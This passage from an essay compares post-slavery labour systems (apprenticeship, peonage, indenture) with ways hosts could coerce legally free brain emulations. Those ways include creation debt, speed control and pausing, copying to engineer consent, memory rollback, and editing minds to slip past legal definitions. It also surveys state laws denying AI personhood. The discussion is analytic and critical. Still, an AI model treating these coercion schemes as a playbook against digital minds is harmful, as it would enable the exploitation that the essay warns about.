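Ransom and Sutch concluded that freedom substantially improved Black Southerners' economic welfare, but that the institutions replacing slavery then held back further progress. Jamaicans had more success getting land. According to Dippel and colleagues, the island had 2,114 small freeholds in 1838, 50,000 in 1860 and 111,957 in 1890. By then, freeholders and squatters were growing 39 percent of its exports, up from about 10 percent in 1850. The government repossessed 18,000 acres of smallholdings for unpaid taxes after 1869, but the number of freeholds kept growing.

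## How a legally free emulation could be bound to its host

Jamaicans who bought land after 1838 could live on it and grow food whether or not a planter hired them. An emulation can live only on a computer, so even if it is legally a free person, somebody has to pay for hardware and electricity for as long as it runs. Its host may also be its employer and its creditor.

Writers on emulation have described several ways a host could exploit this, usually while discussing economics or ethics. They seldom had the aftermath of slavery in mind, so comparing their scenarios with apprenticeship or peonage is mostly inference.

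### Creation debt

Suppose an emulation named Ruth works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her, to be named Nell. Nell would have all of Ruth's training and could start work at once. Hanson used this example in 1994, without the names. Ruth keeps her job, spouse and possessions, and Nell starts without any of these. Ruth agrees if she thinks Nell would find life worth living. Hanson pointed out that Nell might do so even if she started in debt, with a loan for her hardware that she could repay from her wages.

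Nell would then wake up with a creation debt, the money a new emulation owes for its own copying and hardware. Suppose she earns 12 a year, pays 10 for hosting and owes 30. She has 2 left each year for the lender. At 5 percent interest, the first year's interest is 1.5, so her payment reduces the debt by only 0.5. She needs about 28 years to clear it and pays almost 57 in total. At 8 percent, the first year's interest is 2.4, which is more than she can pay, so the debt grows forever even though she hands over everything she has left after hosting.

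| Nell's yearly wage | Left after hosting | Years to repay 30 at 5% | Years to repay 30 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 13 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 12 | 2 | 28 | Never |
| 11 | 1 | Never | Never |

Hanson expected wages to move down this table, because anyone willing to copy herself would keep doing so while the work paid enough. Contract lawyers, for example, would end up earning little more than the lowest wage that any one of them would accept. In his later book he describes wages near subsistence. As wages approach the cost of hosting, even a small debt becomes unpayable.

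A sensible lender would stop offering such loans before that point, and Hanson assumed that emulations would borrow only while they expected to earn well above their minimum. But Nell might borrow when lawyers earn 14 and still owe most of the money when they earn 11. A host who was also the lender could accept her remaining in debt, because he would collect her whole surplus for as long as she ran.

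Alabama had to make quitting a crime to hold Alonzo Bailey to his debt. Nell's host could instead use ordinary commercial law to repossess the machine she runs on, because she has not paid for it. A judge who would never jail a debtor might treat this as a routine repossession.

Hanson also expected lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. He suggested that lenders might discourage deliberate default by refusing to lend to any copy from a defaulter's family, or might lend to the family as a whole. He noted that the law would have to allow this. If it did, Nell could not deliberately default without harming people who shared most of her memories.

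Ordinary humans might also want emulations' debts strictly enforced. Hanson argued that most humans could grow richer even as their own wages fell, provided they owned shares in firms that lent to emulations and a large part of emulations' wages went to repaying the loans. He meant this as a reason for people to accept emulations, but owning those shares would also give many voters a financial reason to oppose debt relief.

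The problem had appeared in fiction by 2015. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, LoadBear is an emulation living in 2040 who lets anyone download and run copies of him on certain terms. The debt for starting a copy must be reasonable, and the copy must either have a fair chance of paying it off or go free. Nobody may charge one copy's debt to the others. Nell's loan at 8 percent would break these terms.

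The story's prices also suggest that a copy might earn little more than his running costs. Renting hardware costs about $7,000 a year, so a copy who works half the time needs to earn $1.60 an hour to cover it. The FAQ advises hosts to let a new copy train so that he can charge more than that. An untrained copy would struggle to do so, because any customer could start another one just like him.

### Rent, speed and the off switch

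LoadBear concedes that whoever runs a copy can presumably slow him down or delete him, and gives this as the copy's short-term reason for keeping his side of the bargain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone could imprison, mistreat or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing. They offer their propositions tentatively, but this one follows fairly directly from how computers work. Hanson had already noted that torturing an emulation would leave no physical evidence. By contrast, E. B. Lyon could find the estate cells when he investigated conditions in Trelawney.

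A host could legally pressure an emulation, without threatening deletion, by raising the price of hosting, as Jamaican planters charged rent on houses that freed people had long occupied. If Nell's hosting went from 10 to 12, she would have nothing left to pay toward her debt, and the host could evict her for falling behind.

He could also change her speed. At half speed she would do half the work, so she would earn 6 and pay 5 for hosting. The remaining 1 a year would not cover the 1.5 in interest, so a loan she could have repaid in 28 years would grow instead. Pausing her would have a similar effect. If the host stopped her for six years while interest ran at 5 percent, her debt would rise from 30 to just over 40, and the interest on it would take everything she had left each year. She would feel nothing during the pause and wake up unable ever to repay. LoadBear's terms urge hosts to stop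 charging interest on a paused copy and to ask for no payments until the copy resumes.

In a later essay, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson argues that an emulation that becomes poor can protect its freedom by running slower to cut its costs. This works for an emulation that has no debts and controls its own speed. Nell could reduce her hosting bill to 1 by running at a tenth of her usual speed, but she would still owe 1.5 a year in interest and would earn much less.

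Speed also affects Nell's dealings with everyone else. At a thousandth of human speed, the slowest Hanson considers, she would experience about ten minutes before a week-long job offer expired. At a thousand times human speed, she would live through about 82 years while waiting thirty days for a court hearing. Jamaican planters made apprentices' free time nearly useless by spreading the same hours differently over the week, and a host could do this far more thoroughly by changing Nell's speed. Running her fast would cost him more in hardware, so he would probably do it only when he had work for her.

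Nell could not easily leave without her host's help. LoadBear's stored state is about 100 petabytes and would take 50 hours to transfer over a typical home connection in 2040, so he could hardly leave unnoticed. A host could demand payment before releasing Nell, much as Cuban officials demanded money for the certificate a Chinese worker needed to move around.

Nell's host might also keep a saved copy of her. A planter lost a worker if she left during the growing season, which gave him some reason to treat her better. Nell's host would have less reason, because if she left, he could start the copy and have the same lawyer at work that afternoon. The law might consider the copy a free person too, but she would start out running on his machine and in debt to him.

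LoadBear's remedy for this is to require the host to give each copy uncensored access to at least one approved outside body, such as the government of Canada. If the host cuts him off, the copy considers himself free and tries to move to another computer. The story shows that this threat can fail. One copy lost his connection and spent what he experienced as thirty years working alone on the project he had been started for. Then he began looking for a way out, and when he found one, the computer shut him down.

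### What Ruth signed for Nell

Ruth agreed to the debt before the copying, and Nell woke remembering that she had signed. LoadBear's copies are in a similar position. Each wakes with memories that end at the original man's death and learns from a prepared script that he is now an emulation and that the terms are already in effect.

There is a reasonable case for holding Nell to the agreement. The law holds people to promises they made years ago, even if they have changed a great deal since. Bostrom and Shulman point out that two copies of a mind can be more alike than a person is to her younger self, and they suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities. In her first minute, Nell is far more like the woman who signed than Ruth will be after 28 years, so it would be odd if the contract could bind Ruth in old age but not Nell that morning.

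Ruth and Nell do not share the consequences of the contract. Someone who signs away her own next five years has good reason to read the contract, because she will suffer if the bargain is bad. A woman who signed an indenture in Calcutta might not have understood it, but she would serve it herself. Ruth keeps her home, her spouse and perhaps a fee, while Nell gets the debt. Ruth may care about Nell, or may think of Nell's future as one of her own, but the host could make a thousand copies with only one signature.

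Courts do not normally let two people impose duties on a third by contract. If the law treats Nell as a separate free person, she presumably owes nothing until she agrees for herself. That would help her less than it seems to, because the host would control her computer when he asked her to agree, and she would have nowhere else to run if she refused.

The host could also keep asking. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use a mind capable of informed consent for work it has not agreed to, but they add that consent is a poor safeguard when someone has "engineered" it. They note that people could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its weaknesses, then use what they learned on every other copy. Suppose the host tries 300 sales pitches, each on a copy of Nell who has heard none of the others. If each pitch has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds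 is about 95 percent. He could then use that pitch on as many copies as he wants. A recruiter in an Indian village could also try again, but a villager who had refused would remember the first conversation.

An emulation's willingness to keep an agreement obtained this way need not fade. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes organizations that replace each worker after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that its loyalties never drift. A host could save Nell just after she agreed and return her to that moment every evening. An indentured laborer might come to regret her contract by the second year, but Nell would never remember more than a day of work under hers. LoadBear's terms forbid such a rollback without the copy's prior consent, but a host might have obtained that too.

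### A fixed term of service

A legislature that freed emulations might still let hosts keep them at work for a transitional period, as Parliament let slaveholders keep apprentices for four to six years. Hosts could argue that they had paid for the copies and that the courts needed time to prepare. This comparison is an inference, since no such emulation law exists. But at the faster speeds Hanson describes, an emulation could experience a four-year term as much longer.

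| How the law measures four years | At 1,000 times human speed | At a thousandth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 4,000 years of experienced service | A day and a half of experienced service |
| Experienced time | Over in a day and a half | Lasts 4,000 calendar years |

If the law measured the term in calendar time, a host would want to run his workers as fast as he could find work for them. Suppose he can sell a year of Nell's work for 12 and pays 10 to run her for that year. He would gain 8 over the term at ordinary speed and 8,000 at a thousand times that speed, if customers would buy that much legal work at the same price. Nell might not last the whole term at the higher speed, since Hanson thought emulations could go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.

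Counting her term in experienced time would limit how much work the host could take from her, but it would let him delay her freedom. He could pause her one experienced day before the term ended and leave her in storage. He would get no more work from her, but he would keep her from working for a competitor, and he could threaten workers who were still running with the same treatment.

Copying would make either term harder to enforce. If the host copied Nell in her third year, the copy might owe the one year Nell had left or a full four. If every copy owed four years, the host could prolong the transition forever by waking a version saved on the first day whenever a term ran out. The British act prevented something similar by freeing later-born children at birth, whereas Cuba's recontracting law of 1860 kept many Chinese workers bound after their terms ended.

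### Hosts who will not take each other's workers

A good lawyer ought to be able to get out of debt. If another host thought Nell could earn 14, he could pay off the 30 she owed, host her himself and let her repay him in about ten years. But hosts as a group would do better if none of them made such offers.

Southern planters had trouble keeping one another from hiring away workers, and legislatures passed enticement laws to deal with it. Hosts might not need a law. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make agreements easier to enforce, partly through "treaty bots", software agents that the parties build together to carry out a deal. They also say that companies could use better coordination to form cartels and resist regulation, although governments could use it to break the cartels up. Applying this to hosts who agree not to hire each other's workers is an inference, but a treaty bot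 that could see every host's list of workers would catch the kind of cheating that let many sharecroppers move.

Nell's options depend on whether the hosts refuse to employ her or refuse to run her at all. A farmhand whom no planter would hire could look for work in town or stay with relatives. If Nell could rent a computer from a company that did not care where she worked, she would be in a similar position and could look for clients herself. If every company that rented computers had joined the agreement, she could not run anywhere after leaving, however good a lawyer she was.

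Hosts could offer a respectable reason for such an agreement. Suppose Nell's host spent heavily on training her in shipping law. A rival could get that training by paying off her debt, and could then copy her. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict digital minds from selling valuable intellectual property that they embody, since otherwise nobody would pay to train them. Hanson foresaw families of copies deciding jointly how many members to make, partly to keep their prices up, so a single member could no longer copy herself freely. These problems are real, and human employers already raise milder versions of them. But because the training is part of Nell's mind, a rule against selling it elsewhere could stop her from practicing shipping law for anyone except her host.

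### One convict, many prisoners

Southern officials who relied on the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for crime needed a conviction for each additional prisoner. If the prisoners were emulations, a prison or the company leasing its inmates could instead copy the ones it already had.

Suppose a court sentences an emulation to one year of labor and the prison makes 999 copies of him. All thousand remember committing the crime. If they all serve the sentence, one conviction produces a thousand years of work. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience a million years of labor in one calendar year. If a prisoner died, a company with a saved copy could replace him without waiting for another conviction.

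The copies could argue that the amendment's exception for punishment covers only a "party" who has been duly convicted, and that nobody has tried a copy created after the verdict. The prison could answer that each copy is as much the man who was tried as the emulation it was copied from. Even if a court accepted that, a thousand people would be serving a sentence that the judge imposed once.

Copies that split off before the crime are innocent of it, but they might still be punished. Hanson asked which copies a court should punish when one of them commits a crime, and he thought holding all of them responsible would be workable, though perhaps not ideal. He had fines in mind where possible, and thought families of copies could buy insurance. If a state combined his rule with forced labor, it could put a whole family to work for one member's offense. That combination is an inference that goes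 well beyond what Hanson proposed.

The offense could be minor. An emulation that cannot pay its host is using someone else's hardware and electricity, and a legislature could define that as theft, much as Mississippi defined a man without work as a vagrant. The emulation would presumably also owe the prison for hosting during its sentence, much as Green Cottenham owed court fees, and could finish the term deeper in debt than it began.

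### Choosing the willing

A host would not need most of these methods if he could find workers who did not want to leave. A planter could only choose among applicants, but a host could copy the workers he liked best. Hanson thought that copies of a single person could fill a large share of all contract lawyers' jobs, and that the people willing to work for the least would soon predominate. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes Bostrom's version of the point, which is that digital workers might be much like slaves without legally being slaves, and that their makers might select them for liking it.

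Shulman explains that an employer could give copies of an emulation psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and examine their software directly, then make more of the copies whose loyalties he trusted. Emulations that did not mind being deleted would have a particular advantage. The employer could save such a worker when she was rested and alert, run a copy for a task of less than an hour, delete it, and start the next task with a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on short tasks. Emulations that wanted to go on living would rather escape than be deleted, and in a fully competitive market they might no longer earn enough to pay for their hosting.

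Some people might accept deletion without being servile. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveler dies. Someone who thinks the traveler survives might see deletion as a kind of forgetting, as Hanson expected.

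It is less clear how docile the selected workers would be. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* answers the economist Bryan Caplan, who had predicted that emulations would be slaves so docile that they lacked human personalities. Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers had valued docility, but he did find that psychologists link submissiveness most strongly to neuroticism, which makes people less productive in most jobs today. This is indirect evidence, since a host could look for a rare person who was both submissive and calm. Still, hosts who want complex work may prefer ambitious people who enjoy long hours over people who simply obey.

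Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating willing servants would wrong them even if they were happy. He considers artificial minds that are as sophisticated as humans but want only to serve people. They enjoy the work and could leave at any time. Nobody has brainwashed them, because they have wanted to serve from the beginning. He removes the usual objections to slavery to see whether anything is still wrong.

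Bales answers that the servants lack autonomy, which he describes roughly as governing oneself instead of having one's desires and actions imposed from outside. Part of his argument is that all their aims depend on somebody else's wishes. Such a servant vacuums, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She arranges her clothes, her guests and her sex life around her husband's preferences. She lacks self-respect because she does not act as though her own life had value apart from his. The servant is a more extreme case, because even this wife presumably has some desires of her own.

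Bales also argues that autonomy depends partly on where a person's desires came from. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is naturally hardworking. Beth is not, until a dean hypnotizes her to be like Ann. The two now have similar motives, but only Ann seems to govern herself. Since everyone's desires have outside causes, Bales needs a way to tell hypnosis from an ordinary upbringing. He suggests asking whether the people who shaped the desires respected the person as an agent. Someone who builds a mind to have whatever desires he chooses fails this test, because he has treated the mind as a tool.

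The case Bales describes doesn't cover Nell, because a copied human arrives with friends, tastes and ambitions unrelated to her host. If the host edited her mind to make her love her work, she would be in Beth's position. If he chose her because she already loved it, her motives would have the same ordinary history as Ann's. Bales also thinks that existing in order to serve impairs autonomy, which might apply to a copy whom the host made only because her motives suited him. But it is harder to believe that this impairs the autonomy of a woman who learned to love contract law as a student, years before anyone thought of copying her.

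The best reply to Bales is that a willing servant loses nothing by being one, because that particular mind has a happy life and would never have existed without the desire to serve. Bales, who connects this reply with the philosopher Steve Petersen, answers that one person can wrong another without leaving them worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm and still act wrongly. Bales also cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life were better than no life at all.

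These examples support the general principle, but neither victim wanted what happened. The wife had ordered something else, and the child would presumably hate being a slave. A willing servant has no contrary wish to override. The reply therefore keeps some force in the case Bales describes, and it has more in Nell's, because a law against running contented copies of her would overrule a choice she might make knowing what it involved. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give a digital mind particular motives, but they would avoid creating one that was likely to be miserable, even if it approved of being created.

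However, the reply covers only willing workers. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A thousand contented Nells would also set the wage for every other emulation that practiced contract law, including those who wanted shorter hours or a different host. A prosecutor looking for coercion among the Nells might find no threats, because none of them had ever tried to leave.

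## When hosts would coerce free emulations, and when they would replace them

A host who can't find workers as contented as those Nells can pay the free wage, force an emulation to work for less, or give the job to a digital worker with less legal protection. Sugar planters had roughly the same options after 1838, and those in British Guiana turned to indentured laborers from India.

### The price of each choice

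In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines an emulation that costs $10 a year to run when the market wage is $100. The other figures here are invented. Guarding a coerced emulation costs $20 a year, and she does a fifth less work than a free one. Her host hires free emulations to do the missing fifth for another $20, so he pays $50 in all, including the $10 to run her. An AI system without legal rights costs $4 a year to run but can do only half the job. If a free emulation does the other half for $50, the host pays $54.

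| Case | Free emulation | Coerced emulation | AI system, with free help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's figures | $100 | $50 | $54 |
| Guarding costs $60 | $100 | $90 | $54 |
| Coerced emulation does half the work | $100 | $80 | $54 |
| Free wage falls to $30 | $30 | $36 | $19 |
| Free wage falls to $12 | $12 | $32 | $10 |

With Hanson's figures, coercion is slightly cheaper than the AI system. That advantage disappears if the host needs more guards or if frightened people do the job badly. Once the free wage falls below $37.50, the host would do better to hire.

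Low wages protect emulations from coercion much better than from replacement. However good his guards are, a host must still spend the $10 it costs to run a coerced emulation, so he gains little by coercing one who earns only slightly more than that. An AI system may be cheaper to run, so it can undercut even her. In this example, the system is worth using if its part of the job would otherwise cost more than $4. That is 4 percent of the job when the wage is $100, and a third of it when the wage is $12.

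Real jobs rarely divide so neatly. A lawyer who has to check every contract the AI system reads will save much less than half her time.

### Would low wages keep emulations free?

The economist Paul Krugman argued in 2006, much as Domar had, that nobody gains by enslaving a worker whose free wage barely covers his keep. Hanson started from this argument. People who worry about poor emulations often propose minimum wages or limits on copying, but Hanson warned that these would keep wages well above running costs and so increase the temptation to enslave. Someone might copy ordinary emulations against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working. To stop this, inspectors would have to keep checking every object that could contain a computer. Hanson thought that letting wages fall to near subsistence would prevent enslavement far more reliably.

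The arithmetic partly supports him. If guards cost $20 and a fifth of the work is lost, coercing a worker costs $10 a year less than hiring one at a minimum wage of $50. If inspectors found one hidden worker in a hundred each year, the fine would have to exceed $1,000, or twenty years' wages, to outweigh that saving.

But his remedy works only if wages fall to the running cost. Caplan's review on Econlib, an economics website, quotes a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson assumes that enough emulations will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing. A successful union would therefore restore the temptation to coerce emulations, as would a minimum wage. Hanson also expects wages to keep covering the cost of training. If a shipping lawyer's wage includes $5 a year for her training, someone who steals a copy of her saves that $5 and can spend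 it on guards.

Copying could also make intimidation cheap. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* commented that if an emulation earned only 0.1 percent more than her running costs, spending another 0.1 percent of those costs on monitoring her would use up the whole profit. But the reader added that a host could punish one emulation severely, then copy her and only pretend that he would punish the copies. If this cost him $1,000 and he made 10,000 copies, the intimidation would cost 10 cents per copy. At a wage of $12, a copy who did a tenth less work would cost him $11.30 in the first year, so coercion would be profitable again.

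Low wages would also make it harder for an emulation to pay off a creation debt, and a host who was her lender could use that debt to hold her without torture or guards.

### Control, debt and complicated work

Hanson's other argument is about the work emulations would do. *The Future of Slavery* describes four ways of dividing power over a worker. Under full control, the owner directs the work closely and uses pain to make the worker do it, as on a galley or in a silver mine. Under mixed control, the worker decides many of the details and keeps part of what she earns. Under debt, she owes payments but mostly chooses her own job and home. Under ransom, she or her associates can buy the owner out, often by taking on a debt.

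Hanson thinks full control would suit some emulation jobs but not most. Complex work depends on attention and judgment, and gives an angry worker many chances to sabotage it. A lender could collect much of an emulation's earnings without ruining her motivation. Even the coal company that leased Alabama's prisoners let them earn cash for overtime, although it could have them whipped.

He concedes that hosts would find emulations easier than humans to monitor and to keep from escaping. He also accepts that if the law allowed slavery, one productive enslaved emulation would be enough, because her copies could fill every job where full control was profitable.

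Debt would plausibly be "good enough" for a host, as Hanson puts it, but that is less reassuring for the emulation. He finds debt fairly unobjectionable because a debtor can usually choose where to work. But Alonzo Bailey owed $15 and could not leave his employer without risking months of hard labor. Hanson writes that the harder it is for a worker to change jobs, the more she resembles a slave under mixed control. Nell would be close to that position if her lender were also her host and no other host would take her.

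### Caplan's case, step by step

Caplan replied in July 2016 that he did not expect every emulation to be a slave, only "a large majority".

He thinks people feel sympathy mainly for other humans, because it evolved to help them cooperate, and that neither the public nor the courts would regard emulations as human. In a later post on Econlib, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat animals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence was episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. A reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and described a story about a person racked with guilt for hurting a robot that shrieked.

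An expert survey gives somewhat better, though still indirect, evidence. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems that can feel. The experts expected moderate public support for protecting such systems from basic harm within a decade of the first one, but only limited support for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important. They also asked respondents to assume that the first such system would be a machine-learning AI rather than an emulation.

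The public might feel more sympathy for an emulation of someone they had known. Hanson expects the first emulations to come from highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Such people would have influential colleagues, and relatives who would notice if they disappeared. The public seems more likely to be indifferent to the thousandth copy of a contract lawyer.

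Caplan points out that humans would at first choose whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. This is hard to dispute, because whoever starts a copy decides where it runs. But volunteers could also choose who scanned them. A successful surgeon would presumably not let a company known for enslaving copies scan her brain, so a host who wanted slaves might have to deceive people, steal their scans or settle for less capable workers.

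He then claims that, morality and law aside, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. This leaves out sabotage and the initiative that no supervisor can order. John Hare, a reader, had once employed a prisoner on work release who could not risk disagreeing with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent the man back to jail. Hare found him more productive later, as a free employee.

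Another reader answered that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers, because an owner can offer a slave every reward a free worker gets and can also threaten him. That is true in principle, but a worker has little reason to believe promises from someone who can break them without consequence.

Caplan makes a better case that slavery would change who gets the money. He thinks owners would earn much more from slaves than from free workers because a slave cannot threaten to quit. This can be true even if slaves do less work. At Hanson's prices, for example, the host loses a fifth of the work but still halves his costs.

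Caplan proposes a test that would be possible only with emulations. A host would make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them "life-or-death incentives" and see what they accomplished. He would then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did worse. The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model cannot tell how hard a worker tried, and this test would give him a much better idea.

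Peter McCluskey, another reader, doubted that the results would be useful unless tasks stayed much the same for a long time. He noted that a human who checked on a fast emulation once a day would visit only once every three or four years of the emulation's experience, and he compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. A host could avoid the problem by running an emulated overseer at the same speed as the workers. McCluskey expected emulated managers to feel empathy for the emulations under them. But Caplan thinks slaveholders chose field overseers for their lack of sympathy, and a host who found one suitable overseer could copy him.

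A host could also check copies against each other by giving one contract in twenty to two copies of Nell. He would pay 5 percent more and would notice when one copy missed a clause the other caught. But two copies of the same person might well decide to skip the same tedious clause, and the host would not detect the omission by comparing their work.

Caplan expects human control to last, partly because hosts will have bred emulations for docility. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend money frightening them, and adds that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them docile. McCluskey asked what would stop emulations from founding companies and getting rich before humans could react. It is hard to see what would if emulations were legally free and some controlled their own hardware, so Caplan's forecast requires nearly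 all of them to start dependent on a host.

Caplan calls his scenario "a great outcome" because he thinks emulations would not be conscious and so, he writes, would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. A reader objected that his test works only if emulations respond to threats as conscious people do. Caplan could answer that software might act frightened without feeling fear, but a judge who accepted that answer would have to ignore the same kind of evidence that convinces everyone that other people feel pain.

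Caplan's argument is most persuasive for work that a host can check easily and hide from outsiders, such as searching thousands of contracts for a missing clause. Hanson's is more persuasive for work like negotiation, where a lawyer who quietly stopped trying could lose her host far more money than he had saved on her wages.

### The slavery research behind the argument

Hanson based much of his case on a review of research on slavery that Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought was too quick. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen gave figures ranging from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. The error matters because Hanson had cited slaves' minority status as evidence against Caplan's forecast, but slaves were a majority in South Carolina.

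Hanson also suggested that failures in the credit market might explain why owners did not let slaves buy their freedom with borrowed money. Historians have described well-developed credit markets that financed the purchase of slaves, though a bank that would lend to a planter might still have refused to lend to a slave. This history is a reason to be less confident than Hanson that better credit discourages slavery. He thought it more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations, and the evidence about credit markets does not contradict that explanation.

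His claim about sexual exploitation was shakier. He called its importance "overrated," saying white men had fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen answered that nobody knows the true figure. In interviews with former slaves, as many as 10 percent told Black interviewers that their father was white. An owner who raped a woman he enslaved was not comparing the cost of guards with the free wage. A host might likewise torture an emulation because he enjoyed it, and low wages would not deter him.

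### Workers whom the law protects less

AI systems are the most obvious substitute for free emulations. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law treats AI as an object wherever the question has been settled. A host therefore owes an AI system no wages and can delete it at any time. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that AI systems already operate in health care and financial markets.

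A host might also benefit if the law gave emulations the kind of personhood corporations have instead of the kind humans have. Alexander and colleagues distinguish people, whose basic rights the law recognizes because of what they are, from corporations, which the law creates for convenience and can dissolve. Those basic rights include freedom from slavery. A corporation can own property and sue, but it also has owners. If a legislature gave Nell a corporation's status, she could have a bank account and someone else could still own all the shares in her.

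Companies might not need complete emulations. A reader of *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* argued that engineers would understand some of the brain's roughly 100 regions long before others and would put the useful ones to work first. Improved pieces of human minds might then take over every important job before anyone had copied a whole person.

Any law that frees emulations must define them, and hosts could profit from workers who fell just short of the definition. No such law exists, so the following examples are inferences. If the law covered only complete brains, a host could remove the parts of Nell that handle smell and hunger. If it covered only emulations with a particular person's memories, he could delete her memories of childhood. If it used Zanichelli and colleagues' scientific standard, he could run a cruder model of her neurons that could still do legal work. After any of these changes,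 the remaining worker might still have feelings. Jamaican planters exploited legal categories in a similar way when they classed house servants as field apprentices to keep them for two more years.

The law might also begin to protect a copy too late. Alexander and colleagues quote a United Nations definition under which a person acquires a legal identity through registration after birth. If emulations had to register within a day of first running, a host could run an unregistered copy for 23 hours and then delete it. At a thousand times human speed, the copy would have worked for more than two and a half subjective years.

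Hosts could also run emulations in places with weaker laws, much as the trade in Chinese laborers moved to Macau. An emulation travels as data, so moving her would cost far less than moving a shipload of people, and her clients might never learn where she was running. Most respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to be produced mainly in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, but some mentioned outsourced locations, the oceans or space.

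### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have passed or considered laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review, Idaho passed one in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for anything in eleven categories, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and nonhuman animals. The ban covers both the legal rights of an individual and those of a corporation.

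The Utah law probably covers emulations, but its wording leaves some doubt. It defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but does not define artificial intelligence, although another Utah act of the same year does. An emulation's lawyer could argue that a mind copied from a living woman is not artificial, and that the law denies personhood only to the things it lists, not to everything nonhuman. The lawyer would probably lose, because a judge would find it easier to call the emulation an AI system or an inanimate object than to invent a new category.

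Tennessee's law, passed in April 2026, leaves much less room for argument. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, a "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". An emulation is software running on hardware. The House approved the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6.

Some accounts of the Tennessee law are out of date. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June, and Orrick, a law firm, says it also excludes AI from the definitions of "human being" and "life". The bill originally defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but according to LegiList, a Senate amendment replaced the whole text with the shorter exclusion.

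Other states have considered similar wording:

- The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny personhood to any software or machine "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which an emulation certainly is. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient.
- The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law and prevent them from being anyone's spouse. If a court applied it to emulations, a woman who had herself emulated could lose her marriage as well as her right to refuse work.
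- Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals.
- A Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, has requested a bill for 2027 under which AI systems, software, hardware and machines would not be persons, as LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports.

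The sponsors' stated reasons have little to do with emulations. Camuel wants to stop criminals from blaming an AI system for what they did with it, and Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents. A bill in Washington State followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights. Courts might therefore hesitate to apply vague wording to a copied person, but they would find it harder to exempt emulations from Tennessee's wording, which plainly refers to software.

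Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, complains that none of these laws expires or requires anyone to review the science. A legislature could free emulations by passing a new law, and a federal law would override state law. The Nonhuman Rights Project has also challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. But if someone runs the first emulation in Tennessee before the law changes, she will not be a person under state law.

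### A competitor that may feel nothing

Legislators could reasonably free emulations and leave AI systems as property. In Caviola and Saad's survey, experts thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be able to feel. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. It also argues that even if they were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced systems makes this problem worse. The argument about architecture favors emulations, which copy the structure of a brain, but the one about swarms might count against them, since a host could run thousands of copies of Nell.

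The most important difference from indenture is that an AI system may feel nothing, in which case nobody wrongs it by making it work all night for free. Indian laborers weakened freed workers' bargaining position but were themselves coerced. An edited emulation, or one running under weaker law abroad, might suffer as they did while pushing down Nell's wage. An AI system would also push down her wage, even if it could not suffer.

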